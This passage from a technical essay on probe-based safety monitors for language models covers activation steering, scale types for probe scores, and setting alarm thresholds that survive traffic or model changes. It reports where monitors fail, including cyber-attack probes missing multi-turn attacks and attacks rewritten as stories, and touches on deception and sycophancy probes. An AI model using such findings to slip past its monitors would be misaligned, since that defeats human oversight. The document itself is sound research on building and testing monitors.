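E_max is the largest possible effect, and EC50 is the dose that produces half of it. Suppose a steering direction has an E_max of 100 and an EC50 of 4 in ordinary chat, so a dose of 4 has an effect of 50. Suppose the same dose has an effect of only 25 when the model works as an agent that uses tools. Either a lower E_max or a higher EC50 could explain the drop.

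| Dose | Chat | Agent with E_max halved | Agent with EC50 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 12 | 75 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 36 | 90 | 45 | 75 |

At a dose of 4, the ratio of agent effect to chat effect is 0.5 both in the case where efficacy has halved and in the case where only potency has fallen. A larger dose will come close to restoring the full effect only in the second case.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, argues that a ratio comparing chat and agent behaviour at a single dose cannot identify what changed. Pinto steered six models towards or away from refusing requests, in chat and as agents, over a range of doses. The midpoint dose, equivalent to the EC50, rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 as an agent for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen 2.5 7B, steered towards refusal, it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. Yet at one dose for each model, the ratios were 1.00 and 1.04, which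 would suggest almost no change. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was below 1 at some doses and above 1 at others. For the Qwen model, it ranged from 0.84 to 10.

The evidence that potency can move in both directions is weaker. Only the Llama result clearly showed potency falling, and the uncertainty range for that change included zero under a stricter rule for excluding high doses. Pinto also uses "coherent efficacy" to mean whether the output still makes sense, so the study does not compare maximum effects in the pharmacological sense. The fitted curves had nearly equal maximum effects in chat and agent settings, but where steering removes refusals, the number of refusals without steering limits the maximum.

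The midpoint of a fitted curve can also mislead. When Pinto steered OLMo 2 7B towards refusal while it acted as an agent, the measured effect was 0.995 at a dose of 30 and about zero at 43. Only 23% of outputs were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The agent's fitted midpoint was about 20 above the chat midpoint, but the observed data crossed the halfway mark about 4 below the chat midpoint. Pinto excluded this case from the main conclusions.

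A developer who moves a steering direction from chat to an agent would therefore need to measure its effect at several strengths in both settings, along with the coherence of the output. A finding such as "strength 6 has the same effect in both" applies only to that strength.

### Why a steering curve does not calibrate a passive reading

Steering has a simple relationship to a probe's score. If a researcher adds α·v to an activation vector h, the score becomes

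w·(h + α·v) + b = s + α·(w·v)

If w·v is 2, adding v three times raises the score by 6. A developer might hope to use the steering curve to work out how much the behaviour changes with each point of score.

But different activation vectors can have the same score. Suppose a probe adds two entries of the vector, and the model refuses only when the first entry is above 4. An ordinary request with entries (1, 5) scores 6, and the model answers it. If a researcher starts from (1, 1) and adds 4 to the first entry, the resulting vector, (5, 1), also scores 6, but the model refuses. The experiment correctly shows how the model responds to (5, 1), but a researcher who concluded that the model refuses whenever the score is 6 would be wrong about the ordinary request.

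Steering can also produce vectors that no ordinary text would. For example, when a model represents weekdays as a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the inside, where there are no days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering in a straight line takes a model's outputs far from normal, while following the curved region where activations naturally lie keeps them closer. Distance along a line also may not represent an amount. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) cites experiments on small recurrent networks in which the inner and outer parts of one axis represented different classes rather than weaker and stronger forms of one class.

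The near-linear range is better evidence of a scale, because log-odds have a unit. Where the line is straight, each extra unit of steering changes the log-odds between two answers by the same amount, so the strength is an interval scale of influence on that choice. But the scale applies only to influence, since a model can strongly represent a user's hostility and still reply calmly.

Sofroniew and colleagues found this separation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply, such as a user casually dismissing chest pains. Emotion scores at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those just before the reply. The scores just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content with a correlation of 0.87. A developer who calibrated a score by steering the reply could not assume that the same value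 meant the same thing in the user's message.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

Unequal noise can also produce the gap between reading and intervening directions that Park and colleagues derived for the final layer. Suppose harmful activations exceed harmless ones by 2 on average in each of two vector entries, but the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. If the entries vary independently, the best linear detector weights each entry by its average difference divided by its variance, which gives (2, 0.02). Moving the average harmless vector to the average harmful one requires adding (2, 2). Steering along the detector's weights would therefore barely change the second entry, even if the model uses it.

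The difference is not always large. Herbster and colleagues found that their probe's direction steered the model successfully and was close to the difference between the averages at every layer. But the difference between averages can steer poorly. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, it moved Gemma 2 9B's score on a two-choice personality test only from 50% to 53%, while directions trained to change the answers reached 97% to 99%.

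Even successful steering does not show that the model normally uses the direction. Testing that requires removing the direction, sometimes called silencing:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

where d has length 1. Suppose a model refuses when the first entry of its activation vector is above 2, while the second entry only tracks how formal the request is. If refused requests also tend to be formal, a developer might find the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). A request with the vector (5, 1) has a reading of 3.8 along d. Removing that component leaves about (2.7, −2.0), so the model still refuses. Subtracting 10 times d gives (−1, −7), and the model stops refusing. Steering works because a large enough push along d eventually changes the first entry too.

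In 2026 an independent researcher compared how well directions worked for detection, steering and silencing on two behaviours: refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. The researcher derived the directions from differences between averages and from logistic regression. Most directions detected the behaviour with an AUC of at least 0.91, and all of them could steer it, but silencing often failed.

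| Model and behaviour | Does removing the difference between averages work? | Does removing the logistic regression direction work? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2, refusal | No, refusals rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Yes | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | No | Not at three of four training checkpoints |

In Gemma 2, removing the main source of variation within each class before recalculating the averages changed the effect from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 17. This suggests that the original direction had partly captured an incidental property. The test is small and covers only two behaviours, so it can't establish how often a direction that detects a behaviour fails to suppress it when removed. A failed removal is also ambiguous, because later layers may rebuild the missing information from other parts of the activation vector.

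### What causal evidence adds to a monitor

Causal tests can show that a direction can affect a behaviour and does not merely accompany it. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with 35 of their emotion vectors while it chose between activities. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's description raised its preference rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Under the standard chess rating formula, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would then have about a 77% chance with "blissful" and a 15% chance with "hostile". Emotions whose scores had better predicted preferences without steering tended to have larger effects when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 vectors. The test used only one steering strength, half the length of a typical activation vector, so it does not show whether doubling the activation doubles the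 effect.

When a monitor tracks the model's own conduct, removing the direction it measures can show whether that direction affects the model's behavior. If it does, the developer can also intervene on it when a score crosses the threshold. Two of the steering methods that Herbster and colleagues tested change only the activations of tokens on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary, with larger corrections for tokens further past it. These methods preserved the model's general abilities better than steering every token. But they were designed to scale the correction with distance, so their success does not show that tokens further past the boundary were more dishonest.

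A more direct test of activation strength would use readings taken without steering. A developer could sort ordinary replies into groups with low, middle and high readings, remove the direction from each, and compare how much the behaviour falls. If it fell more in the groups with higher readings, the readings would at least rank how much the direction influences the model.

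## What each scale type permits when setting a threshold

An operator can set a sound threshold on a score that only ranks requests, because the alarm depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls. Averages, uncertainty bands and multiples of a normal level require more than a ranking. If an alarm uses them with a score that only ranks requests, whether it fires can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether the developer stored scores before or after the sigmoid.

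### One score and one threshold

Suppose a developer applies any strictly increasing function g, such as the sigmoid, to every score s and to the threshold t. If s > t, then g(s) > g(t), so every old alarm remains. If s ≤ t, then g(s) ≤ g(t), so no new alarm appears. The error rates therefore stay the same. However, the threshold has to change along with the scores. A developer who switched to sigmoid outputs but kept a threshold of 5 would never see another alarm, because those outputs never exceed 1.

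So a strictly increasing recalibration can't reduce a monitor's errors if the threshold moves with the scores. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) saw this in *ConformalGuard*, where they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each email was phishing. They used validation data to choose a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. On new emails, it flagged 4.0% of the legitimate ones and caught 93.8% of the phishing and spam. Recalibrating the scores with temperature scaling or isotonic regression gave exactly the same figures. The scores were probabilities the model stated in words, not activations, but the proof applies to any score.

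### Setting the threshold by rank

An operator can choose a threshold using only a sample of harmless requests. Suppose the sample has 9,999 scores, and the monitor raises an alarm for any score above the 9,990th smallest. If a new harmless request is exchangeable with the sample, meaning that every ordering of the 10,000 scores is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10,000. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Ties can only lower this probability.

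For n harmless scores and a target false positive rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If k is larger than n, the sample is too small. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 harmless requests.

*Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) applies this rule, known as split conformal calibration, to detect faulty stretches of data from a particle detector. The detector recorded the calibration sample and the test data weeks apart, so they may not be exchangeable. The paper assumes they are and checks this by measuring the false positive rate on clean test data. The operator of a misuse monitor could do the same with reviewed traffic.

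The 0.1% is also an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that results for different new cases are not independent, because they all use the same calibration sample. If the scores in that sample are unusually low, the threshold will be too low for every later request. With 9,999 independent scores, there is a 5% chance that the actual false positive rate is above about 0.16%.

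Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter rule that limits this risk. The simplest version sets the threshold at the highest of m harmless scores. The true false positive rate can exceed α only if all m scores fall in the lower 1 − α of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

An operator needs 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is at most 0.1%. An operator with 9,999 cases could use the fifth-highest score as the threshold instead of the tenth-highest. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives an upper bound on the false positive rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so an operator can compare several before choosing one.

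This stricter rule requires independent cases, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. In one of Gao's tests, on an AI agent using business software, the calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless cases. That was too few even for a 10% target, so Gao set no threshold. Without one, the monitor raised no alarms, so its false positive rate of zero was not evidence that it worked.

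To limit false alarms per task, the operator also has to set the threshold by ranking whole tasks rather than individual steps. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. Gao solves this by taking the highest score from each harmless task and ranking those maximums, which again uses only the order of the scores.

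A ranking with few distinct values leaves few places for a threshold. Bista and colleagues also set thresholds by rank, using a separate sample of 2,000 legitimate emails and a target of flagging 1% of legitimate emails. Claude had used only 11 distinct scores, and its threshold flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails and caught 87.5% of the bad ones. GPT-4o had used ten, and its threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails but caught 56.4% of the bad ones. When GPT-4o's answers were sampled randomly, averaging three per email instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the share of bad emails caught from 28.5% to 73.2%.

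The experiment is weaker evidence that ranking beats ordinary threshold selection. Claude's earlier false positive rate of 4.0% was too far above the target to be due to chance, given 1,705 legitimate validation emails. The first method's handling of tied scores or a difference between the samples may have caused this.

### Averaging over tokens

Suppose two requests have four tokens each, with these probe scores (logits):

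| Request | Token logits | Mean logit | Mean probability | Highest logit | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, −12 | 0 | 0.74 | 4 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

B has the higher mean logit, but A has the higher mean probability. A's −12 cancels its other three tokens in the mean logit, but the sigmoid maps it to nearly 0, which limits how far it can lower the mean probability. A threshold of 0.25 on the mean logit flags only B, and a threshold of 0.7 on the mean probability flags only A. A has the higher maximum on both scales.

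*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) describes every summary that avoids this reversal. If a summary is continuous, treats all tokens alike and gives the same comparisons after any increasing transformation of the scores, it must either ignore the scores or amount to picking the one at a fixed rank, such as the highest or third highest. The median qualifies when the number of tokens is odd. When the number is even, the usual median averages the two middle scores, so the developer should pick one of them instead.

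The mean logit and the mean probability can both be useful. The mean logit equals the probe's score on the average activation vector, because a linear probe gives the same result whether averaging comes before or after the weighted sum. Kramár and colleagues train their basic linear probe on this averaged score, so its weights are fitted to the mean logit. If the token probabilities are calibrated, the mean probability is the expected share of harmful tokens. A developer can't assume the two averages are interchangeable, but can test both on labelled requests and keep the one with fewer errors.

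If equal steps in the logit mean equal amounts of something, averaging logits is sound. For weights wᵢ that add up to 1,

Σ wᵢ(a·sᵢ + b) = a·Σ wᵢsᵢ + b

so changing the unit and zero point changes every average in the same way. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) therefore counts weighted means among the functions that suit inputs on a shared interval scale.

A moving average can break this rule through its starting value. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested computes

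mⱼ = 0.5·sⱼ + 0.5·mⱼ₋₁, with m₀ = 0

and takes the highest mⱼ. Suppose every token scores 2 and the threshold is 1.8. The averages are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so the alarm comes at the fourth token. Subtracting 4 from every score and from the threshold should change nothing on an interval scale. Now every token scores −2, the threshold is −2.2, and the first average is −1, so the alarm comes at the first token. The starting value of 0 counts as an extra token with a score of 0, which is a low score in the first case and a high one in the second. Starting the average at the first token's score removes the problem.

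### Combining features and sharing thresholds

Adding sparse feature activations requires a common unit. Suppose one text has an activation of 4 for "insult" and 1 for "threat", and another has 1 and 3. The sums are 5 and 4. A developer can double the threat feature's activations and halve its decoder vector without changing the autoencoder's reconstruction. The sums then become 6 and 7, and the second text ranks higher.

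Multiplying the activations avoids this, because the products are 4 and 3 before the change and 8 and 6 after it, so their order stays the same. Marichal and Mesiar report that when each input has its own ratio scale and the result must also be on a ratio scale, the only continuous combinations are products of powers of the inputs. But a product is zero whenever one feature is inactive, so this monitor would miss a threat that contained no insult. If each input has its own ordinal scale, any continuous combination whose comparisons stay the same when the inputs are rescaled depends on at most one input.

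An operator can give each feature its own threshold and raise an alarm if either activation exceeds its threshold, which avoids combining the numbers. This requires only that each feature's activations be ordered, because applying the same increasing transformation to a feature and its threshold doesn't change that feature's alarms. Alternatively, the operator can train a classifier, which learns a weight for each feature. If a change of unit doubles a feature's activations, halving its weight restores the same score.

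The same difficulty arises when several models share one threshold. Suppose 0.1% of harmless requests score above 5 on one model's probe and above 11 on another's. A threshold of 5 for both would flag far more harmless traffic on the second. Both probes could have perfect interval scales and still differ in their units and zero points. The operator could instead set each threshold at the same rank, such as the top 0.1% of harmless scores, which equalises the false positive rates but not the share of harmful requests missed. Alternatively, the operator could calibrate each probe's scores to the probability of harm and apply the same probability threshold to both.

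### Bands, multiples and severity tiers

Some monitors send uncertain cases for review, and a simple way to define these is as scores within a fixed distance of the threshold. With a threshold of 3 logits and a distance of 1, the band runs from 2 to 4. In probability, the threshold is 0.95 and the band runs from 0.88 to 0.98, so it extends more than twice as far below the threshold as above it. A band with the same upper end that was symmetric in probability would start at about 2.5 logits. A symmetric band therefore assumes equal steps, and the developer has to decide whether the steps are equal in logits, in probability or on some other scale. Setting two separate thresholds requires only that the scores be ordered. For example, the monitor could review requests that score between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of harmless traffic and block requests that score higher.

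A rule such as "raise an alarm at three times the usual level" needs a ratio scale. If the usual logit is −2, three times that is −6, which is lower than usual. The problem is harder to see with a sparse feature, whose activation is never negative. Suppose the usual activation is 2, which puts the threshold at 6. If the encoder's bias were lower by 1, the usual activation would be 1 and the threshold 3. A text that scored 5 and raised no alarm before the change would now score 4 and raise one.

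A threshold set three standard deviations above the mean needs only an interval scale, since changing the unit and zero point changes the scores and the threshold together. It doesn't fix the false positive rate, which would be 0.13% if harmless scores followed a normal distribution but could be as high as 10% for other distributions. A threshold set by rank avoids this uncertainty. An operator can say that a monitor raised three times as many alarms as last week, whatever the scale of the score, because a count of alarms has a true zero.

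Severity tiers require that more severe requests score higher, which an ordinary detection test doesn't establish. Bista and colleagues divide emails into four tiers by rank among legitimate emails. Each email gets

p = (1 + number of legitimate sample scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the sample. Emails with p above 0.10 pass. Those above 0.01 go to an analyst, those above 0.005 go to a specialist, and the system blocks the rest. If new legitimate emails are exchangeable with the sample, at most 10% of them will receive any intervention, at most 1% will reach a specialist or be blocked, and at most 0.5% will be blocked. These limits need only order. But the tiers describe how unusual an email's score is among legitimate emails, not how much damage the email could do. A crude lottery scam could land in the top tier and a careful attempt to steal a hospital's passwords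 in a lower one.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FP, a missed harmful request costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a request with a probability p of being harmful, the expected cost of an alarm is (1 − p)·C_FP and the expected cost of no alarm is p·C_FN. An alarm is cheaper when

(1 − p)·C_FP < p·C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $99, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. In log-odds, the threshold is log(C_FP/C_FN) = log(1/99), or about −4.6. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends training the classifier on the data as they are, then using its estimated probabilities and the costs to make decisions.

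The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also stresses. Suppose an overconfident probe's score is always twice the true log-odds. A threshold of −4.6 on the score then corresponds to true log-odds of −2.3, or a probability of 9%. The monitor would not flag a request with a 5% chance of being harmful, although missing it has an expected cost of $4.95 and flagging it only $0.95.

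*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probabilities only need to be right at the threshold. If all requests that score above it have more than a 1% chance of being harmful and all those below it have less, the decisions are the best possible for that score, even if a stated 60% really means 90%. An operator who is unsure how common harmful requests are needs calibration over a wider range, because the right score threshold depends on that rate. For a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the 1% threshold falls at a score of 2.3 if 1 live request in 1,000 is harmful, and at 4.6 if 1 in 10,000 is.

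*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that the best rule using only the score is to apply the cost-based threshold to correctly recalibrated probabilities. This holds even when cases with very high scores are less likely to be harmful than cases with moderately high scores, because correct recalibration gives the very high scores lower probabilities.

Costs can also determine a band for human review. The proof in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) compares three options for a calibrated score: pass the case, review it at a fixed cost R, or act on it automatically. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Review is cheaper than passing the request when p·C_FN > R, and cheaper than blocking it when (1 − p)·C_FP > R. Requests should therefore go to review when

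R / C_FN < p < 1 − R / C_FP

If a review costs $1, blocking a harmless request costs $20 and missing a harmful one costs $1,000, the review band runs from a 0.1% to a 95% probability of harm. Without review, the threshold for blocking would be about 2%. In log-odds, the band extends 3.0 below that threshold and 6.9 above it, so a band symmetric around the threshold would be a poor choice even on a perfect interval scale.

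An operator without calibrated probabilities can still take costs into account by measuring the errors at each candidate threshold. At a threshold of 0, the hypothetical monitor described earlier flags 20% of harmless requests and misses 5% of harmful ones. At a threshold of 5, it flags 2% of harmless requests and misses 20% of harmful ones. If a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $99, the totals are as follows.

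| Policy | Test with 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests | A million live requests, 100 of them harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0 | $695 | About $200,000 |
| Threshold of 5 | $2,000 | About $22,000 |
| No alarms | $9,900 | $9,900 |

The lower threshold is best in the test, but in live traffic both thresholds cost more than having no monitor, so the operator should look for a threshold above 5. This calculation needs the two error rates, the costs and an estimate of how common harm is. It doesn't use the scores as probabilities, so any increasing transformation of the scores would lead to the same alarms.

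### Which operations need which scale

| Operation | What it needs from the score |
|---|---|
| Comparing one score with one threshold | Order |
| Setting a threshold by rank among harmless scores | Order, and new traffic exchangeable with the sample |
| Choosing a threshold by measured errors and their costs | Order, and labelled cases |
| Taking the highest token score, or the score at another fixed rank | Order |
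| Using two separately chosen thresholds, with review between them | Order |
| Raising an alarm if either of two scores exceeds its own threshold | Order within each score |
| Assigning severity tiers | Order that follows severity |
| Averaging over tokens, including moving averages | Equal steps |
| Using a symmetric uncertainty band | Equal steps |
| Setting a threshold several standard deviations above the mean | Equal steps |
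| Adding several features | Equal steps and a common unit |
| Using a multiple of the usual level | A true zero |
| Sharing one numerical threshold between models | The same unit and zero in every model |
| Setting a threshold from costs alone | Calibrated probabilities, at least near the threshold |

The table lists what each operation requires for its result not to depend on arbitrary choices about the numbers. An operator can still average an ordinal score and find by testing that the resulting alarms are accurate. The average is then a new score, and comparing it with a threshold requires only that its values be ordered.

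### Classifier or measuring instrument

On one view, this last point settles the matter because a monitor is a classifier, and the operator should judge it by how often it is wrong. A spam filter can work well even if nobody claims that its score measures how much spam an email contains.

The probe that Alves and Vermeersch trained to predict whether answers were correct supports this view. Its raw probabilities were less well calibrated than those of a language model asked to judge the answers. But when they chose thresholds so that 95% of the accepted answers were correct, the probe accepted 62.1% of all answers and the judge accepted 0.5%. When they chose the probe's thresholds on nine tenths of the data, the thresholds met their targets on the remaining tenth.

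A monitor can classify better at a chosen threshold while its overall ranking gets worse. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals to focus on false positive rates of up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for 10% false alarms, it caught 81.1% of refusals, up from 77.8%, and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The method isn't reliable, since a version aimed at a 5% limit did worse than the original.

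The opposing view is that a threshold chosen this way has no meaning outside the sample used to set it. A doctor can apply a fever threshold of 38°C with a new thermometer in another country because the degree is defined independently of the patients used to choose the threshold. A probe score above 5 means only that a request scored higher than nearly all the harmless requests in the sample. If a security company becomes a customer and its ordinary work scores 6, the operator can't tell from the number 5 whether to raise the threshold.

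The guarantee for rank-based thresholds weakens quickly when traffic changes. Bista and colleagues note that if the old and new distributions of harmless cases differ by ε, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, a threshold with a target false positive rate of α can produce a rate as high as α + ε. If a new kind of request replaces 1% of harmless traffic, a monitor set for a 0.1% false positive rate could reach 1.1%, eleven times its target. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds set for a 10% rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

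Defenders of the classifier view can reply that the operator should then collect a new sample and set the threshold again. They can also point out that a true measurement wouldn't keep the error rates constant. A thermometer works just as well at the finish line of a marathon, but many more healthy people there will have a temperature above 38°C, so the usual threshold no longer separates the sick from the healthy. The reading still has the same meaning, so the doctor knows how hot the runners are.

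This reply works for false alarms, because harmless requests are plentiful and easy to keep collecting. It is weaker for missed attacks, because no operator has thousands of real attempts to build a biological weapon from which to measure a miss rate. A monitor tested only on petty fraud has no measured error rate for anything worse. An operator might assume that a threshold that catches moderate cases will also catch worse, untested ones. That assumption treats the score as a measure of severity, so the operator needs evidence that the score rises with severity.

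The scale an operator needs depends on the claim the operator wants to make. Ferrante and colleagues quote Ernest Adams and co-authors, who took the same position on Stevens's rules. "At a threshold of 5, the monitor flagged 0.1% of last month's harmless requests" is a claim about counts, so it is true or false whatever the score measures. "The requests above 5 are the most dangerous ones" requires a score that ranks requests by danger. "Requests are twice as dangerous as last month" requires a ratio scale of danger.

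The classifier view is therefore correct for a monitor whose operator tests it on current traffic and claims only the error rates found there. Even that claim needs more detail than a threshold alone. Gao proposes recording what the monitor predicts, when it reads the score, what counts as one case and which population was used to set the threshold, along with four other items. By this standard, none of the four monitors Gao examined had a valid alarm policy, although three had AUCs above 0.87 for individual cases and the fourth had an AUC of 0.92 for individual attempts at a task.

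## Whether thresholds hold when the traffic or the model changes

Operators set a threshold using past traffic and one version of a model, then apply it to new traffic and often to a newer model. In tests published in 2026, thresholds set to flag 1% or 5% of harmless requests often flagged several times that share after the traffic or model changed, even when the probe still ranked requests almost as well as before.

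A uniform shift in the scores can change a threshold's error rates without changing the AUC. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, harmful scores follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation, and the threshold is 2.33. The monitor flags 1% of harmless requests and misses about 5% of harmful ones. If a model update adds 1.3 to every score, the requests keep the same order and the AUC stays the same, but the monitor now flags 15% of harmless requests. If the update subtracts 1.3 instead, the monitor flags almost no harmless requests and misses 36% of harmful ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false positive rate when the harmless traffic changes.

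### Gemini's probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each probe, they chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates on validation data:

loss = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ weights

False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on look-alikes a weight of 2. Look-alikes are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach worked. The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight for look-alikes affected only the overall test score, and the validation loss was (50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate)/55. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point lowers this loss only if it reduces the miss rate by more than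 ten points.

The test data also included very long prompts, in which the harmless examples averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code.

| Monitor | Short harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Probe using maximum token scores | 1.88% | 8.35% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
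| Selected probe, highest windowed average | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The linear probe failed because it averages its score over the whole prompt. Suppose an attack of 100 tokens scores 6 on every token and sits among 900,000 tokens of code that score −2. The mean is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 for the code alone. Using the highest token score instead makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

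The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. On long prompts, it missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts, even though its training and validation data contained no long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave similar results on them, with 1.34% of attacks missed and 1.17% of harmless prompts flagged, but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe did worse when the attacks changed in other ways, missing 26% of those spread over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

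The choice of weights also affected the results. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1. At that weight, a probe of the selected design flagged only 0.37% of long harmless prompts but missed 9.96% of long attacks. They raised the weight to 5 because the miss rates were too high.

### Two thresholds instead of a symmetric band

Kramár and colleagues first tried a symmetric band, in which a language model classified every request scoring within δ of a threshold t. This ignored the difference in harm between blocking an ordinary user and letting an attack through. They later used two thresholds and had the language model classify the requests between them.

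The researchers replaced the band with two thresholds that can move separately. Their method starts with the language model classifying every request, then hands requests over to the probe from both ends of the ranking. If the probe passes the k lowest-scoring requests and blocks the m highest-scoring ones, the total added error is

L(k) + R(m)

where L and R are the extra weighted errors at the low and high ends. Suppose passing the lowest 1,000 requests would add 0.1 points of error and blocking the highest 1,000 would add 2 points. The method hands over the low end first because it saves as many language-model calls for less error. Unlike a symmetric band, it needs only the order of the scores and the measured errors.

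Oldfield and colleagues' cascade computes further terms of a larger probe only when the probability of harm is between τ and 1 − τ. With τ at 0.1, this band runs from 10% to 90%, or from −2.2 to 2.2 in logits. The band is centred on 50%, so it is symmetric on both scales, but a developer can't move one end without moving the other.

Using the two thresholds to send fewer than 10% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than having Flash classify everything, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The researchers found the plotted results by trying many thresholds on the test data, so the experiment shows how well a good pair can work, but not whether a pair chosen in advance would keep working on new traffic.

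### The same threshold on other kinds of text

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another asks how to kill a person. The paper then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

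A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, depending on the model. Overfitting may explain some of this drop. Tsatsos trained the probes for this test on all 450 XSTest prompts, and a probe tends to give its own training examples more extreme scores than new ones. If the threshold came from those scores, it would have been too high for any new prompts.

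At their default threshold of 0, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The overall false positive rate therefore depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary requests and 35% of harmless requests that sound harmful. If the harmful-sounding requests make up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall rate is 1.3%. If their share grows to 10%, the rate rises to 4.4%, although the probe still flags the same percentage of each kind.

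Other studies found similar changes. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of one collection of harmless prompts, and the same thresholds flagged 27% to 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. Thresholds set on half of those safe prompts flagged about 5% of the other half. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate in one domain and applied it in another, for all 380 ordered pairs of 20 domains. The AUC was at least 0.79 for every pair and the median false positive rate was 7%, but in the worst 5% of pairs the rate reached 26% to 31% or more. With Platt scaling, the calibration error still rose from 0.023 within a domain to 0.156 across domains.

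The rate can also fall. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold to select the top 10% of positions in a general text collection. The same threshold selected 3.8% of positions in answers with many numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions.

Small samples could explain some failures of this kind, but probably not the one Gao found. A threshold with a target false positive rate of 10% flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%), although the calibration data had given 95% confidence that the rate was at most 8.9%. If the calibration and test data came from the same distribution, a result this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

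Deception probes have the same weakness. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe that separated deceptive replies from ordinary control replies with an AUC above 0.998. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the control replies, it missed only 4% of deceptive replies on one dataset. But it also reacted to honest replies in conversations about deception, so a threshold set on ordinary chat would not limit false alarms there.

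Moving the threshold can't fully separate harmful from harmless requests when their scores overlap. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) applied probes to 70 harmless requests that closely matched harmful ones. At its original threshold, each probe flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70. The probes' AUC fell from at least 0.996 on the original test to between 0.701 and 0.860. Even with new thresholds chosen on labelled matched pairs, the error was still 0.23 to 0.33.

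### Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier

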